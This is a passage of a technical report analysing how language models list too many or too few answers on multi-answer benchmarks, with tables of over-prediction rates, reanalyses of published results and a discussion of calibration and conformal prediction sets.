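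The crystals come from ten databases, 25 from each, and include porous metal-organic frameworks, organic crystals, alloys and inorganic compounds. Of the 250 keys, 86 have one answer, 79 have two and 85 have three or more. The mean is 2.51 answers per key, so keys in the last group average about 4.5. Xu and colleagues selected the crystals for variety, using key length as one of six features, so this even mix may not be typical of crystals in general.

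### How the models scored

| Model | Jaccard | Penalized Jaccard | Precision | Recall | Mean list length | Over-prediction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.589 | 0.533 | 0.683 | 0.731 | 2.61 | 27.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.495 | 0.398 | 0.565 | 0.837 | 4.99 | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.453 | 0.380 | 0.525 | 0.727 | 4.53 | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.405 | 0.340 | 0.509 | 0.639 | 3.80 | 42.0% |
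| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 0.355 | 0.314 | 0.470 | 0.479 | 2.11 | 30.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.212 | 0.186 | 0.281 | 0.288 | 2.43 | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.256 | 0.299 | 2.36 | 31.2% |

GPT-5.4 was the most accurate model and over-predicted least often. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second in accuracy but had the highest recall and the highest over-prediction rate, with lists about twice as long as the answer keys on average. Penalized Jaccard, which lowers the score of any list longer than its key, widens the gap between these two models from 0.093 to 0.135 but doesn't change the order of the seven.

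Nearly all of the original gap comes from the questions with one correct answer, where GPT-5.4 has a Jaccard score of 0.779 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 0.514. The two are nearly tied on questions with two answers (0.432 and 0.427) and on those with three or more (0.542 and 0.541). An extra plane lowers the score most when the key is short. Adding one to an otherwise perfect list halves the score if the key has one answer, but lowers it only to 0.8 if the key has four. Gemini 3.1 Pro's long lists therefore probably lowered its score mainly on the questions with one answer.

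Most of these models now have successors. In November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's newest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) covers Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and mentions Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The table is therefore more useful as an example of how to interpret over-prediction rates than as a guide to current models.

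### What the rate adds to accuracy

The over-prediction rate is worth reporting separately because less accurate models do not always over-predict more. Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two least accurate models, over-predicted less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, which rank second to fourth in accuracy. Models with similar rates can also differ greatly in accuracy. GPT-5.4 over-predicted on 27.6% of questions and Doubao-Seed-2.0 on 30.0%, but their Jaccard scores are 0.589 and 0.355.

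The rank correlation between Jaccard and the over-prediction rate is only about 0.14, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and −1 means that the orders are opposite. But seven models are too few to show that the two are unrelated. Without GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.83, so among the other six, the more accurate models tended to over-predict more.

The over-prediction rate follows mean list length more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.79, but length doesn't fully determine it. GPT-5.4 over-predicted least often even though its lists were longer on average than those of Doubao-Seed-2.0, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

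The mean can also make a model look better at judging length than it is. GPT-5.4 listed 2.61 planes on average, close to the keys' 2.51, and Xu and colleagues describe the two as "essentially matching". However, 69 of its lists were too long, by at least 69 planes in total. Over the whole test, it listed only about 25 more planes than the keys, so its short lists must have fallen short by at least 44 planes in total.

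Gemini 3.1 Pro's over-prediction rate doesn't show how many extra planes the model listed. It listed about 620 more planes than the keys contain, but only 133 of its lists were too long, so those lists must have averaged at least 4.6 extra planes.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how they decide what to list, and less in raw capacity. This fits the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro better than it fits the whole table. Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave lists about as long as GPT-5.4's but got far fewer planes right, which Xu and colleagues themselves attribute to trouble identifying the planes.

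### Fixed-length lists and margins of error

A rule that always names one plane would never over-predict on this test. Always naming two would give a rate of 34.4%, and always naming three would give 66.0%. Kimi-K2.5's rate of 34.0% is almost the same as that of always naming two, a rule that needs no knowledge of the crystal and no estimate of uncertainty.

The next table compares each model's over-prediction rate with the constant-length baseline for its mean list length. The published key lengths group together all keys with three or more answers, so the baselines for the models with the longest lists are minimums.

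| Model | Over-prediction rate | 95% margin of error | Constant-length baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.6% | ±5.5 points | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.2% | ±6.2 | at least 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 44.8% | ±6.2 | at least 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 42.0% | ±6.1 | at least 66.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 30.0% | ±5.7 | 37.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 34.0% | ±5.9 | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.2% | ±5.7 | 45.8% |

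Every model is below its baseline, as expected if the models adjusted their lists to the questions. The Jaccard scores are separate evidence that GPT-5.4 did so. When a key has one answer, any list that isn't exactly right scores at most 0.5. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.779 on these questions, so it must have named only the correct plane on at least 56% of them. It also got the exact set right on 37.6% of all questions, which would be hard to do without adjusting the length of its lists to the key.

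The case for Kimi-K2.5 is much weaker, since it got the exact set right on only 10.4% of questions and a few very long lists could explain why its over-prediction rate is below its baseline. Suppose a model named two planes on 224 questions, one plane on 19 and 20 planes on seven, all chosen at random. Its lists would average 2.43 planes, the same as Kimi-K2.5's, and its expected over-prediction rate would be about 34%. Checking for this would require the length of each list, but the published table contains only averages.

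Gemini 3.1 Pro's over-prediction rate on this kind of question was 25.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's, a difference too large for the margins of error to explain. But GPT-5.4, Doubao-Seed-2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 are all within 6.4 points of one another. Their order could easily be due to chance, and ruling that out would require results for each question.

These margins are approximate because the calculation assumes a random sample of questions, whereas Xu and colleagues selected theirs for variety. The margins also don't measure how much a model's rate would vary between runs, since Xu and colleagues ran each model only once. They used a single prompt template, so different wording might have changed the rates.

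Claude Opus 4.6's over-prediction rate is less certain than its margin suggests, because 35 of its outputs were unreadable. Excluding them raises the rate to about 36.3%, above Kimi-K2.5's published rate, and raises its Jaccard score from 0.209 to 0.242. It would then no longer be the least accurate model, unless Kimi-K2.5 also had enough unreadable outputs that excluding them would raise its score above 0.242.

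### Equivalent planes

In a perfectly cubic crystal, the three axes are interchangeable, so (100), (010) and (001) are equivalent. Reversing the sign of the nonzero index in each gives three more. All six planes have the same spacing and contribute to the same peak. pymatgen's source code groups planes at the same angle into one family if their indices are the same numbers in a different order or with different signs. It records how many planes are in the family and uses one to represent them all.

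The answer keys seem to follow this practice, since 86 of them have just one answer. A key that included equivalents would have at least two, because every plane is equivalent to the plane with all its signs reversed.

If the key lists only (100), a model that names all six planes in the cubic example gets credit for one and has five surplus answers, for a Jaccard score of 0.17. A model that names only (010) scores zero. Yet every plane the two models named does produce the peak.

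In the crystal with a repeating unit of 4.00 by 4.00 by 4.02 ångströms, the (100) and (001) planes have slightly different spacings. They therefore belong to separate families, and an answer key for their merged peak includes both. If all three sides were 4.00 ångströms, the planes would belong to the same family, and listing both would be an over-prediction.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer gives no credit for equivalent planes. They note that 38 of the crystals are cubic, where a plane can have up to 48 equivalents. They expect a scorer that accounts for symmetry to narrow the gaps between models without changing their order, but they haven't tested this.

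Merging equivalent planes would shorten some lists and leave the keys unchanged, so it could not raise any model's over-prediction rate. Cubic crystals make up 15.2% of the test, so they could account for up to 15.2 percentage points of a model's rate. Merging could lower a rate by more than that, because crystals of every other kind also have equivalent planes.

Equivalent planes could explain much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's surplus. Its overlong lists had at least 4.6 extra planes on average, which is in the range expected if it often wrote out whole families. For example, naming all six members of the (100) family instead of just one adds five planes. This is only a guess, but anyone with the model's outputs could check it in minutes.

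The length penalty reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's Jaccard score by 8% on QMOF, a database of metal-organic frameworks where the model scored highest (0.796), and by 35% on OQMD, a database of inorganic compounds where it scored lowest (0.320). The same pattern holds roughly across all ten databases. These results are consistent with the model listing more candidates when it was less sure, but they don't establish that it did.

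But inorganic crystals tend to be more symmetrical than metal-organic frameworks, which gives a model more equivalent planes to list. Surplus planes also lower the Jaccard score, so a low score may result from long lists rather than from difficulty. Comparing list length with recall, after merging equivalent planes, would avoid the second problem because surplus planes don't reduce recall.

### No opportunity to abstain

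The prompt includes the instruction "Identify ALL Miller indices (hkl) for the HIGHEST peak" and a note that several planes may contribute, but it doesn't specify whether equivalent planes count separately. A model that follows "ALL" literally might list every member of a family even with no uncertainty about the answer.

The prompt also includes no option to decline and no description of how Xu and colleagues will score the answers. Every answer key contains at least one plane, so an empty list always scores zero. Because abstaining was never a reasonable option, the experiment can't show that models inflated their lists instead of abstaining.

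Some models may have abstained anyway. If Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes explained in prose that it couldn't determine the planes, the scorer would have recorded those replies as unreadable. Xu and colleagues don't report what the 35 outputs contained, so these outputs could just as well be formatting errors or unfinished answers.

The experiment didn't measure uncertainty in any other way, such as by asking the models how confident they were in each plane or repeating the questions to see whether the answers changed. Xu and colleagues attribute over-prediction to uncertainty when they contrast GPT-5.4's rate of 27.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 53.2%, but their data don't test this interpretation. Gemini 3.1 Pro might have been less sure of its answers, or it might have needed less confidence to include a plane.

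Part of the disagreement may be over the word "calibration". In discussing the least accurate models, Xu and colleagues contrast identifying the correct planes with "calibrating how many to predict". If calibration means choosing the right number of answers, the over-prediction rate by definition measures one kind of calibration error, giving too many answers. But the rate can't show calibration in the strict sense without a record of the models' confidence.

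A few changes would make the benchmark a better test of the proposal. The prompt could state a scoring rule, offer a way to decline, give the 0.30° range, and ask for one plane per family. Xu and colleagues could also create questions with no correct answer by pairing a plot with the structure file of a different crystal, chosen so that none of its planes produce a peak near the tallest one in the plot.

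## How often models list too much or too little in other tasks

In the diffraction benchmark, three of the seven models gave lists much longer than the answer keys. On most other tests with several correct answers, models are more likely to list too few, and some systems often return nothing. The direction of the error also changes with the number of options, the way researchers collect the answers and the search system a model uses. A model's over-prediction rate on one test is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

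### Search agents that add extra answers

In *DeepSearchQA*, the benchmark of 900 search prompts from January 2026, Gupta and colleagues sort each response into one of four classes: fully correct, partially correct, fully incorrect, or complete with extra answers. They call the last class hedging and report its share of all responses, which is low for any agent that rarely finds every answer. A fairer measure is the share of hedged responses among those that found everything:

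$$\frac{\text{complete with extras}}{\text{fully correct} + \text{complete with extras}}.$$

The last column of this table applies the formula to the published results.

| System | Found every answer | Complete with extras, share of all responses | Complete with extras, share of those that found every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 76.4% | 10.3% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 Pro High | 73.3% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
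| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.5% | 9.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 High | 66.0% | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 56.0% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| o4 Mini Deep Research | 48.2% | 7.8% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.8% | 5.9% | 18.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28.2% | 4.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 18.9% | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 14.7% | 1.9% | 12.9% |

By the published share, GPT-5 High hedges more than three times as often as Claude 4.5 Haiku. Among responses that found every correct answer, that large gap disappears and the order reverses, with 9.9% for GPT-5 High and 12.9% for Haiku. Haiku's higher rate could be due to chance, because only about 130 of its responses found every correct answer, and the difference has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

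The published share mostly reflects how good an agent is at searching. Across the ten systems, its rank correlation is 0.84 with the share of responses that found everything, but only 0.20 with the conditional rate. o3 Deep Research ranks highest on both measures of hedging. Its conditional rate is about twice GPT-5 High's, a difference too large to be chance.

Conditional rates are hard to compare across systems because each system's rate covers a different set of questions. The few questions that Haiku answered completely were probably easier than average, and an agent may be less likely to add extra answers to an easy question. An evaluator with the results for each question could avoid this problem by comparing two agents only on questions where both found every correct answer.

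Partially correct and fully incorrect responses can also list too many answers, so neither measure is the over-prediction rate. Gemini Deep Research Agent's over-prediction rate could be anywhere from 10.3% to 33.9%, and Haiku's from 1.9% to 87.2%.

All ten systems date from 2025, so these percentages describe an older generation of agents. Kaggle, which ran the evaluation, hosts a leaderboard open to newer agents.

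Gupta and colleagues describe hedging as giving many low-confidence answers to raise recall. Some of their examples look like doubt, such as an agent that names both Brazil and Italy as the winner of the 1994 World Cup, or one that gives the capital of Australia as "Canberra or Sydney". But an agent that includes Pluto in a list of planets may simply believe that Pluto is one. In a real failure, GPT-5 Pro had to find the botanists in a library collection who had never held a particular professorship. It found the botanists but didn't filter them correctly, which looks more like a neglected instruction than a hedge. Gupta and colleagues also found that lists grew when agents didn't recognize two names for the same thing. They didn't record how confident the agents were, so their results can't show how much of the surplus came from doubt.

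### Tests on which models list too few answers

In *SATA-BENCH*, 25 of the 27 models selected too few options on average. The exceptions were Grok 3 Think and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which selected 0.06 and 0.18 too many per question. GPT-4.1 selected only 0.04 too few, but Llama 3.1 70B selected 1.12 too few. Llama's precision was 90%, among the highest in the test, but its recall was only 61%.

Xu and colleagues suspect that models select too few options because they are trained and tested on questions with a single correct option. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. When they told three models to examine each option in turn, the average shortfall rose from 0.25 options to 0.64. Stating the true number of correct options reduced it to 0.08.

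How answers were collected mattered much more for seven small open-weight models. Xu and colleagues first looked at the probability each model gave to each option's letter as the first token of its reply, and kept the options above a threshold. All seven models selected too few options this way. When the researchers then asked a separate yes-or-no question about every option, average recall was higher than average precision for three of the seven.

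The largest change was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which went from selecting too few options to selecting far too many on the same questions. Its precision fell from 72% to 40% while its recall rose from 46% to 90%. Its selections were now wrong by an average of 5.7 options. The average answer key has only about 3.6 options, so the errors must come mainly from selecting too many.

In another method, the models picked one option at a time until they chose "None of the above" or a confidence rule stopped them. All seven models selected the right number of options more often with this method than with either of the others, but none did so on more than 38% of questions.

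Genetics questions show a similar tendency to leave answers out. In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on questions about human genes, including three kinds with several correct answers: a gene's related proteins, its alternative names and where it is active in the body. Precision was almost always higher than recall. Across models, F1 also correlated more strongly with recall (0.96 to 0.97) than with precision (0.69 to 0.86), which suggests that the models differed mainly in how many correct answers they missed. These averages over many questions can't show how many individual lists were too short, but the pattern is consistent across tasks and models.

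In another task from the same benchmark, models had to describe what a gene does using terms from a standard vocabulary, with or without abstracts of papers about the gene. With the abstracts, they gave fewer valid terms and more unsupported ones. These two changes can offset each other and leave the length of a list the same, so length alone isn't enough to judge whether a list got worse.

Zhang and colleagues measured list lengths in *QO-BENCH*, their benchmark of database-style questions about corporate news, 735 of which have list answers. The systems tested all use the same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, but differ in how they get information from 22,984 articles. The last column of the table below leaves out empty lists.

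| How the system gets its information | Recall | Median size ratio | Lists over twice the key's length | Empty lists | Non-empty lists over twice the key's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives all the relevant articles | 52.2% | 0.67 | 1.2% | 17.1% | 1.4% |
| Queries a database built from the articles | 37.9% | 1.75 | 41.9% | 11.8% | 47.5% |
| Searches once | 25.2% | 0.50 | 4.9% | 32.7% | 7.3% |
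| Searches repeatedly | 23.9% | 0.25 | 10.7% | 48.8% | 20.9% |
| Reads summaries of the whole collection | 3.8% | 0 | 2.0% | 61.4% | 5.2% |
| Reads summaries about matching companies | 0.9% | 0 | 0.3% | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| Receives no articles | 0.6% | 0 | 9.9% | 59.3% | 24.3% |

In six of the seven systems, the median list was empty or shorter than the answer key. The search systems gave short lists because they missed relevant articles. The one that searched once found only 32.4% of the articles that supported the correct answers. But even when the model had all the relevant articles, about half of its 570 wrong lists were empty or incomplete. In the other half, the model made a mistake such as confusing the announcement of a merger with its completion.

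The system given no articles is the most relevant to the calibration proposal. It had to answer from memory and knew almost none of the answers (its recall was 0.6%). It returned an empty list on 59.3% of questions and a list more than twice as long as the key on 9.9%. When the same model had all the relevant articles, these rates were 17.1% and 1.2%. Removing the evidence therefore increased both behaviors, but the model still abstained much more often than it inflated the list. The 9.9% is a share of all questions, including those with empty lists. When the model did give an answer, about a quarter of its lists were more than twice as long as the key.

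The database system's long lists had a different cause. A language model extracted events from the articles in advance, and a program then answered each question by querying the database of those events. No model was involved in that second step, so uncertainty while answering cannot explain why 41.9% of the lists were more than twice as long as the key. Some of the extra answers came from real events missing from the key, which covers 614 events, while the database contains about 5.6 times as many. For one question with two companies in its key, the system also returned Trimble, which had announced and completed acquisitions in the relevant year.

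### Tests with errors in both directions

*TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models on licensing exam questions about traditional Chinese medicine. The 2,386 questions with more than one correct answer each have five options, of which an average of 3.50 are correct. Most of the models selected too few options, but the detailed results for seven models include cases of selecting too many as well as too few.

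| Model | Mean number selected | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.40 | 92.4% | 90.4% | 90.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.25 | 92.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.84 | 85.3% | 93.2% | 87.7% | 44.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.82 | 76.3% | 83.4% | 77.8% | 18.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.61 | 74.2% | 77.2% | 73.6% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.84 | 81.3% | 42.2% | 51.4% | 4.9% |
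| Gemma-3-270M | 0.90 | 69.0% | 20.2% | 30.7% | 0.0% |

Qwen2-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have almost the same F1. On average, though, Qwen2-7B selects about a quarter of an option too few, and Qwen3.5-9B selects about a third of an option too many. A user who wanted to avoid wrong answers would prefer Qwen2-7B, while one who wanted to avoid missing correct ones would prefer Qwen3.5-9B.

On average, 70% of the options on this test are correct, so a model that selected options at random would have a precision of about 70%, however many it selected. OLMo-2-13B selects 3.61 options on average, very close to the average number of correct options, but its selections are little better than chance. Its precision is 74.2%, and its recall is 77.2%, compared with 72.2% for random selections of the same length.

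Huang and colleagues also compared each model's confidence on questions it got right and questions it got wrong, measuring confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's top two letters. The average difference in confidence between the two groups was 9.5 for Qwen2.5-14B, 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B and less than 1 for OLMo-2-13B. OLMo's answers were closer in average length to the answer keys than Qwen3.5-9B's were, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. This comparison is rough because the scale of the measure varies between model families.

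The scorer might account for some of the extra selections. It counts every letter from A to E in a reply, so it could count stray letters in a wordy answer as selections.

Wrong selections were far more common in a test with many more options. *TeleEval-OS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 models from around 2024 could match a new telecommunications work ticket with similar past tickets. One version has 500 questions about planned changes to the network, with an average of 109 options each. GLM-4-9B-Chat selected at least one correct ticket on 92.6% of these questions but avoided wrong tickets on only 2.0%, so it mixed right and wrong tickets on at least 90.6%. ChatGPT-4o selected a correct ticket on only 49.0% of questions, but it avoided wrong tickets on 15.4% and had a higher F1 (20.8% against 16.8%).

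These rates depend on which tickets a selection contains, not how many, so they don't directly show over-prediction. A model that selected every ticket would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. GLM-4-9B-Chat's scores are close to these, which suggests that it often selected many tickets.

### What could explain the direction

The same model could list too few answers on one test and too many on another just because the tests offer different numbers of wrong options. Suppose a model selects 80% of the correct options and 5% of the wrong ones on every test, and questions have an average of 3.5 correct options. It then misses an average of 0.7 correct options per question, but selects more wrong options when more are offered.

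| Options per question | Correct answers missed | Wrong answers added | Average list length minus key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.08 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.33 | −0.4 |
| 109 | 0.70 | 5.28 | +4.6 |

The three rows have five options, as in the Chinese medicine test; ten, which is roughly typical of *SATA-BENCH*; and 109, as in the larger telecommunications test, though that test's answer keys may not average 3.5 answers. The model's judgment is equally good in all three rows, but it lists too few answers in the first two and far too many in the last.

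Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took both of the larger tests, fits this pattern. In *SATA-BENCH*, it selected 0.46 too few options on average, with a precision of 88%. In the test with 109 tickets, 86% of its selections included at least one wrong ticket. But the tasks also differ in other ways. Whether two tickets are similar enough is partly a matter of degree, whereas a news story is more clearly about wheat or not. None of these studies changed the number of wrong options while keeping the questions the same, although that experiment would be easy to run.

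The answer format alone doesn't determine whether a model lists too much or too little. Open search puts no limit on what an agent can add, which could lead to longer lists than fixed options do, but it also gives the agent more chances to miss answers, as the short lists in *QO-BENCH* show.

Key length matters as well. Every key in *SATA-BENCH* has at least two answers, so a model can never over-predict by giving two. In the diffraction benchmark, about a third of the keys have only one answer, so a list of two is too long for those questions. *SATA-BENCH* models fell further short on questions with longer keys, but those questions also differ in subject and number of options. The law and biomedicine questions have 15 options, with more than five correct on average, while the news questions have six options, with an average of 2.4 correct. A breakdown by key length alone can't separate these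 influences.

The effect of model size isn't consistent. In the Chinese medicine test, Qwen3.5-2B selected 1.84 options on average, which was too few, and Qwen3.5-9B selected 3.84, which was slightly too many. But the even smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B had an exact match score of 14.9%, three times that of the 2B model, so the 2B model's very short selections may be a quirk of its training. In *SATA-BENCH*, Llama 3.1 405B had a smaller shortfall than the 70B version, but among the three Claude 3 models the shortfall grew with size, from 0.22 options for Haiku to 0.35 for Sonnet and 0.52 for Opus.

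Prompt wording could explain some of the differences too. The diffraction prompt asked for "ALL" the planes, while the *SATA-BENCH* prompt said that at least two options were correct. Experiments have shown that stating a number changes list length, but none of these studies compared "list all" with a more neutral instruction on the same questions.

The best evidence comes from experiments that changed one thing at a time. Xu and colleagues collected answers in different ways from the same model on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues kept the language model the same but changed its access to the articles. Both changes greatly affected list length, so a difference between two published over-prediction rates may come from the setup as much as from the models.

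### What to report beside accuracy

A table comparing models should include the shares of lists that are too long, too short and empty, with separate rows for each key length. Without this breakdown, two models with very different tendencies can look the same. Suppose models X and Y each answer 300 questions, 100 for each group of key lengths, and all their outputs are readable.

| Model | Correct answers in key | Too long | Right length | Too short, not empty | Empty |
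|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 50% | 45% | 0% | 5% |
| X | 2 | 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| X | 3 or more | 5% | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| Y | 1 | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Y | 2 | 25% | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Y | 3 or more | 25% | 30% | 20% | 25% |

Both models have an overall over-prediction rate of 25%. Model X tends to give about two answers to any question, so it often lists too many when the key is short and too few when the key is long. Model Y over-predicts equally often at every key length and abstains on a quarter of the questions. It over-predicts on a third of the questions it answers, compared with 26% for X.

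The full table would also have columns for unreadable outputs, an accuracy score such as F1, and the number of questions, plus a row for questions with no correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues released their systems' predictions, and Huang and colleagues released each model's output for every question in the Chinese medicine test, so anyone could build this table for both benchmarks without rerunning the models.

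## Testing whether a longer list means an uncertain model

If surplus answers come from doubt, a model should give more of them on the questions it is less sure about. Testing this requires a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on the list, and a comparison between questions answered by the same model, because two models may need different amounts of confidence before they include an answer. Researchers can measure confidence in several ways. There is good evidence that doubt makes some models abstain, but much less evidence that it makes models write longer lists.

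### Doubt and its rivals

Suppose a model answers 100 questions that each have one correct answer, and over-predicts on 25 by listing more than one answer. An evaluator with a separate measure of the model's confidence can split the questions into the 50 with the highest confidence and the 50 with the lowest. If 5 of the over-predictions fall in the high-confidence half and 20 in the other, the model over-predicts more often when it is less confident. A split of 12 and 13 would suggest that over-prediction is largely unrelated to confidence.

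The questions in each comparison should have the same number of correct answers. As that number rises, there is less room for over-prediction, and some measures of confidence fall.

Accuracy is not a valid measure of confidence here, because every over-prediction includes at least one wrong answer. Long lists would therefore correlate with low accuracy even if the model were certain of every answer it gave.

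Doubt has several rivals as an explanation for surplus answers, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The model gives the surplus answers middling probabilities, and adds more of them when it is less sure |
| Fixed habit | Lists are about as long on questions the model is sure about as on the rest |
| The prompt | Removing a stated number shortens the lists but doesn't change the model's confidence in each answer |
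| Failure to filter | The model firmly rejects the surplus answers when asked whether each one meets the question's conditions |
| Failure to merge | The surplus disappears once the evaluator combines different names for the same answer |
| Confident mistake | The model gives the surplus answers high probabilities, and still lists them when wrong answers cost more |

A low probability for the surplus answers isn't enough to show that a model is uncertain about the question. The model might list Mercury, Venus and Earth as the planets without moons, despite assigning a 99% probability to Earth having one, only because it habitually gives three answers.

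The explanations can also combine. A prompt that asks for "ALL" the answers might lower the model's threshold for including an answer, but add candidates only where the model is already uncertain. The prompt and the uncertainty would then both cause the longer list, and changing either would shorten it.

### Confidence when several answers are correct

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a poor measure of confidence when a question has several correct answers, as Wang and colleagues' example of the headache drugs showed. They tested 15 methods on MACE, their benchmark of 12,000 factual questions on six subjects, including awards, rivers and types of number. Each question has one, two, four or six correct answers but asks the model to name just one. The wording hardly changes with the number of correct answers. For instance, a question about who won an award might have one correct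 answer if it covers a single year, and more if it covers a wider range of years.

The table shows five of the methods for LLaMA-3.1-70B. The model's accuracy rose with the number of correct answers, so a good measure of confidence should have risen too. The last column gives the AUROC for all the questions together, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

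| Method | Confidence, one correct answer | Confidence, six correct answers | AUROC, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | 51.3% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Stated confidence in one answer | 94.8% | 92.3% | 55.8% |
| Stated confidence in several candidates | 81.9% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Probability of "true" when asked to check the answer | 79.2% | 75.4% | 66.7% |
| The same, with other candidates shown | 88.1% | 87.8% | 71.1% |

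Confidence didn't rise under any of these methods. Agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70B model but only 5.6 for the 8B version, which seems to have fewer correct answers to alternate between. The sharpest drop came when the model rated several candidates at once, perhaps because it divided its confidence among correct answers. Stated confidence in a single answer barely changed, but it was always above 90% and hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

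Wang and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on agreement. They sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and add up the probabilities with which the model generated them. If a model would answer the headache question with acetaminophen 30% of the time and ibuprofen 60% of the time, its total confidence is 90%. A model guessing among hundreds of drug names gives each a tiny probability, so the few in the sample add up to very little. Counting how often each answer appears in the sample wouldn't work, because those shares always add up to 100%.

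This method had an AUROC of 76.7% on the full mix of questions, slightly better than agreement, and it did just as well without the grouping step. But AUROC only measures how well a method ranks answers, so the probabilities could all be too high or too low. The total also estimates whether the model can name one correct answer, but to find out why a list is too long, an evaluator needs to know how sure the model is of each entry.

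### Sets built from probabilities

In conformal prediction, a fixed rule determines the length of a list from the model's probabilities. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the procedure for multiple-choice questions in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose an evaluator wants lists that contain the correct option 90% of the time, and has 99 held-out questions with known answers. The evaluator scores each question as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The 90th-lowest score becomes the threshold.

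If that score is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. The set has one member when the model gives four options probabilities of 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and three members when the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, applied this procedure to two small open-weight models. Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, answered 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions with one correct option each. The sets' coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, coverage target and type of probability. Their size varied more, as these results for a 90% target show.

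| Model and language | Accuracy | Average share of options in the set | Sets with every option | Sets with one option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 63% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 78% | 40% | 5% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 86% | 55% | 1% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 89% | 67% | 0.2% |

Less accurate models needed larger sets. Jais's Arabic sets were almost useless, since choosing 90% of the options at random would give the same coverage. Results in the two languages aren't directly comparable, because the exams differ in subject, level and number of options.

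Set size followed accuracy but barely reflected calibration. Mariya computed the sets twice, once from the raw probabilities and once after temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make overconfident probabilities less extreme. Scaling greatly reduced the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For Qwen in English, the error fell from 0.388 to 0.068, but the average set had 2.51 options both times. In Arabic, it fell from 0.487 to 0.035, while the average set went from 3.25 options to 3.26.

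This makes sense because the threshold comes from the same probabilities. If the probabilities are all too extreme, the threshold shifts to compensate. A set's size then depends mainly on how well the probabilities separate the correct option from the others. Average set size can therefore be a poor measure of calibration, even when a strict rule connects size to probability.

A more accurate model can also have larger sets than a less accurate one, as Ye and colleagues found when they tested nine families of open-weight models on five tasks. Larger models sometimes had larger sets than smaller ones, and fine-tuning models to follow instructions tended to increase set size.

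When a model writes its own list, the evaluator doesn't know the model's threshold for including an answer, which could change from one question to the next. The list can also contain different answers from a set built from probabilities. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, sets built from model probabilities contained the right answer to 73–76% of trivia questions with corrupted background text. When the same number of answers was sampled from a standard model, they included the right one only 5–35% of the time.

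An evaluator could build a conformal set for each question, ask the same model to write its own list of answers, and compare their lengths. If the written lists were longer on questions with larger conformal sets, after accounting for the number of correct answers in the key, their length would carry some of the same information about uncertainty. If the two lengths were unrelated, the length of the written lists would depend on something else.

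### Asking for a probability for each answer

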